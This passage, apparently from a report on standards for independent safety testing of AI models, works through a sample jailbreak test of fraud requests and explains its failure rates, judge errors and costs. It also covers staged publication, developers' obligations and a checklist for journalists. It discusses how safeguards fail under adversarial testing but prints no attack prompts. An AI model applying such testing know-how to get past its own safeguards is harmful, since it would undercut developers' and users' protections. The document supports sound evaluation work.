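| 5. Subject check | A former bank-fraud investigator read the 20 answers, each to a different request, and judged 15 usable |
| 6. Available tools | An older free model gave equally usable answers to 13 of those 15 requests within five tries. Timed web search: not done |
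| 7. Interests | We sell email filters. Nobody paid for this test. Neither of us has worked for, advised or applied to an AI developer in the past four years |
| 8. Withheld material | We blacked out details that would make the messages ready to send. A university group has read the full versions and confirms that we removed nothing else |
| 9. Source of requests | 150 harmful requests drawn at random from a public set of 900 about fraud, each checked against the developer's usage policy, plus 50 harmless look-alikes that we wrote. We posted a hash of the list on 6 October |
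| 10. Counts | The judge flagged 180 of 750 outputs in A and 75 of 750 in B. Results by type of scam are in the attached file |
| 11. Repeats | The rates below are averages per try. We report no best-of-5 rate, because nobody read every flagged output |
| 12. Intervals | Failure rate in A: 22% (95% interval 16–28%). In B: 8% (4–12%) |
| 13. Judge error | In A, the judge caught 20 of 22 failures and wrongly flagged 4 of 78 harmless outputs. In B, it caught 7 of 8 and wrongly flagged 3 of 92 |
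| 14. Controls | The model refused 5 of 250 harmless requests in A and 30 of 250 in B, by an automatic count. There was no jailbreak, and we tested no other model for comparison of failure rates |

For each configuration, the testers picked 100 of the 150 harmful requests at random and labelled one output from each. In A, 20 of the 24 outputs that the judge had flagged were harmful, and so were 2 of the 76 that it hadn't flagged. The judge flagged 24% of all outputs in A, so the failure rate is

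24% × 20/24 + 76% × 2/76 = 22%

The same calculation for B gives 8%. The intervals allow for the small number of hand labels and for the 750 outputs coming from only 150 requests. The difference between A and B is 14 percentage points (interval about 6 to 22), so chance is a poor explanation for it. But the system prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 12%, which matters to a company planning to use it.

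The work takes about 20 hours, or a long day each for the two testers with some help:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Drawing and checking the requests, writing the look-alikes | 3 |
| Writing the script and trying it out | 3 |
| Running the test | 2 |
| Writing the rubric, labelling 200 outputs, second reading of 40 | 5 |
| Fraud investigator's reading and comparison with the older model | 3 |
| Calculations, form and write-up | 4 |

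API charges depend on the number of tokens and vary widely between models. This estimate assumes $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, for both the model and the judge. If a request with its instructions averages 300 tokens and an output averages 1,500, including the model's reasoning, the 2,000 outputs cost $6 for input and $150 for output. The judge reads about 1,500 tokens per output and writes 100, which adds $40 and brings the total to just under $200. If the model reasons at length and averages 10,000 tokens per output, the $150 rises to $1,000. Testers should replace these assumptions with the prices on the developer's website and the token counts from their trial run.

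Labour is the larger expense. At $50 an hour, 20 hours come to $1,000.

The result would support the headline "Through its API, Model X answers about a fifth of plain scam requests, and a short instruction cuts that to 8%".

The result wouldn't support the claim "Model X hands fraudsters a powerful new weapon". The older free model matched 13 of the 15 usable answers, so the testers have evidence of a weak safeguard but very little evidence of new danger.

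### Would a standard do more harm than good?

#### Delay

If testers had to finish all fourteen items before publishing, quick tests would lose their main advantage, which is speed.

They don't have to, because they can publish in stages:

1. **Launch day:** the output, with items 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and "pending" beside the rest. The headline claims only that the failure happened.
2. **Within two or three days:** the repeat, the subject check and the comparison with available tools.
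3. **Within a week or two:** the rate, if the tester wants to claim one, with items 9 to 14.
4. **After a fix or an agreed deadline:** the withheld prompts.

Testers should post each stage on the same page with a dated list of changes, so that people who follow an old link find the newer result. A tester who finds something dangerous should tell the developer at once and fill in the form later.

The weakness of staging is that the first report gets most of the attention. If the repeat fails on day three, few of the people who read the launch-day story will hear about it. The first headline therefore has to be one the tester could stand by even if every later stage went badly, such as "Model X produced this answer once in 12 attempts" rather than "Model X is easy to break".

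Haste also has drawbacks. In the dispute over Fable 5, the detailed comparison with weaker models came out 18 days after the export controls, so taking an extra afternoon for item 6 would have done little harm.

#### Unpaid testers

Many jailbreaks come from people who test models in their spare time. A standard that only a security firm can meet would stop some of them from reporting their results, and they may be the testers with the least commercial interest in what they find.

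The amount of work depends mostly on the claim. For an existence proof, the tester already has most of the entries, and sending the prompt another 20 times takes minutes. The subject check is harder, since a hobbyist may not know a fraud investigator or a chemist. A tester who can't find one can honestly write "not done", and the output still shows that the safeguard failed. Hand-labelling takes hours, but only people who publish percentages need to do it.

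The standard should also be short. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1, at about 19 pages, with the medical journal editors' committee's conflict-of-interest policy, which is about one page, a length a volunteer will read. According to a summary by UK AISI, the French AI evaluation institute advises those who can't do everything to start with what is relevant to a decision. If nobody will use the test to choose between two models, the tester can skip ranking them and spend the time repeating the failure.

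#### Ammunition for developers

The third and most serious worry is that a developer that dislikes a result can search the form for a "not done" and use it to dismiss the whole report. Developers have more staff, more data and better lawyers than any hobbyist, and they can always ask for another control.

A missing item weakens only the claims that depend on it. If a tester never measured the judge's errors, the reported percentage is doubtful, but an output that a competent person has read and confirmed as a failure still counts. A developer with a serious objection can name the item it disputes and release its own evidence, such as its record of which model answered. Complete entries also protect testers. For example, a logged model name would have settled part of Anthropic's objection to the launch-week jailbreak of Fable 5.

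McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports frequently omit basic details of method, so developers aren't in a strong position to demand perfection from outside testers. A company that rejects a test for lacking an error margin should expect readers to check whether its own reports include error margins.

These answers only partly resolve the worry, because a tester who writes "not done" four times still looks less reliable than one who omits the same four things and sounds confident. Honest testers will be at a disadvantage unless readers ask the confident ones the same questions. Medical journals helped with a similar problem in clinical research by adopting a common checklist, CONSORT, for reports of trials. Quick testers mostly publish on their own blogs, where no editor can require a checklist, so journalists and customers would have to press for one.

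### What developers owe in return

Testers can't record a configuration that the developer conceals or changes without notice. Three changes by developers would make the form much easier to fill in.

A dated model name should refer to the same model for at least a few months. Developers should also give each release of their filters a version number and return it with every API response. Testers of Fable 5 could then have known each time its safeguards changed, without learning how the filter works.

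**Notice of rerouting.** The app and the API should both show a notice every time a different model answers or the developer has deliberately weakened an answer, including in later messages of the same conversation. Without this notice, customers don't know which product they are getting. Developers may fairly object that it helps attackers work out what a filter blocks, but attackers can often guess that from a refusal anyway.

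**Research access.** Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can attack a system without risking their access to it. Most quick testers don't meet that standard, even if they have few ties to the developer, because one automated ban can end the test. A research account with a named contact, higher usage limits and a way to appeal closure would help. The account should not give the developer a right to veto or delay the report, because that would reduce the tester's independence more than the account increased it.

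Developers have begun to give a few chosen evaluators more access, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published in September 2026, calls on all leading companies to let such evaluators work inside them. Transluce now counts more than 200 signatories. The letter also asks companies to help those evaluators be open about their methods and access. It does nothing for outsiders who buy ordinary access and run a quick test on their own. Developers could extend the first two changes to everyone at once, since neither requires them to decide who counts as a researcher.

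### A checklist for journalists

Before reporting a quick test, ask the tester:

- Which model answered, through which route, and on what date?
- Are you claiming that the failure can happen, or how often it does?
- How many attempts did you make, including the ones that failed, and did the failure happen again?
- Has someone who knows the subject read the whole answer?
- Could people get the same thing from an older model or an hour of searching?
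- If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of, where did the requests come from, and what is the margin of error?
- If there is a ranking, did every model get the same requests and number of tries, and did you check the judge on each model?
- What do you sell, who paid you, and what have you left out?

Anyone reporting the test should then ask the developer which of these answers it disputes and what evidence it will release. If the tester can't say how many attempts there were, the report should describe the failure without a percentage and leave "easily" out of the headline.
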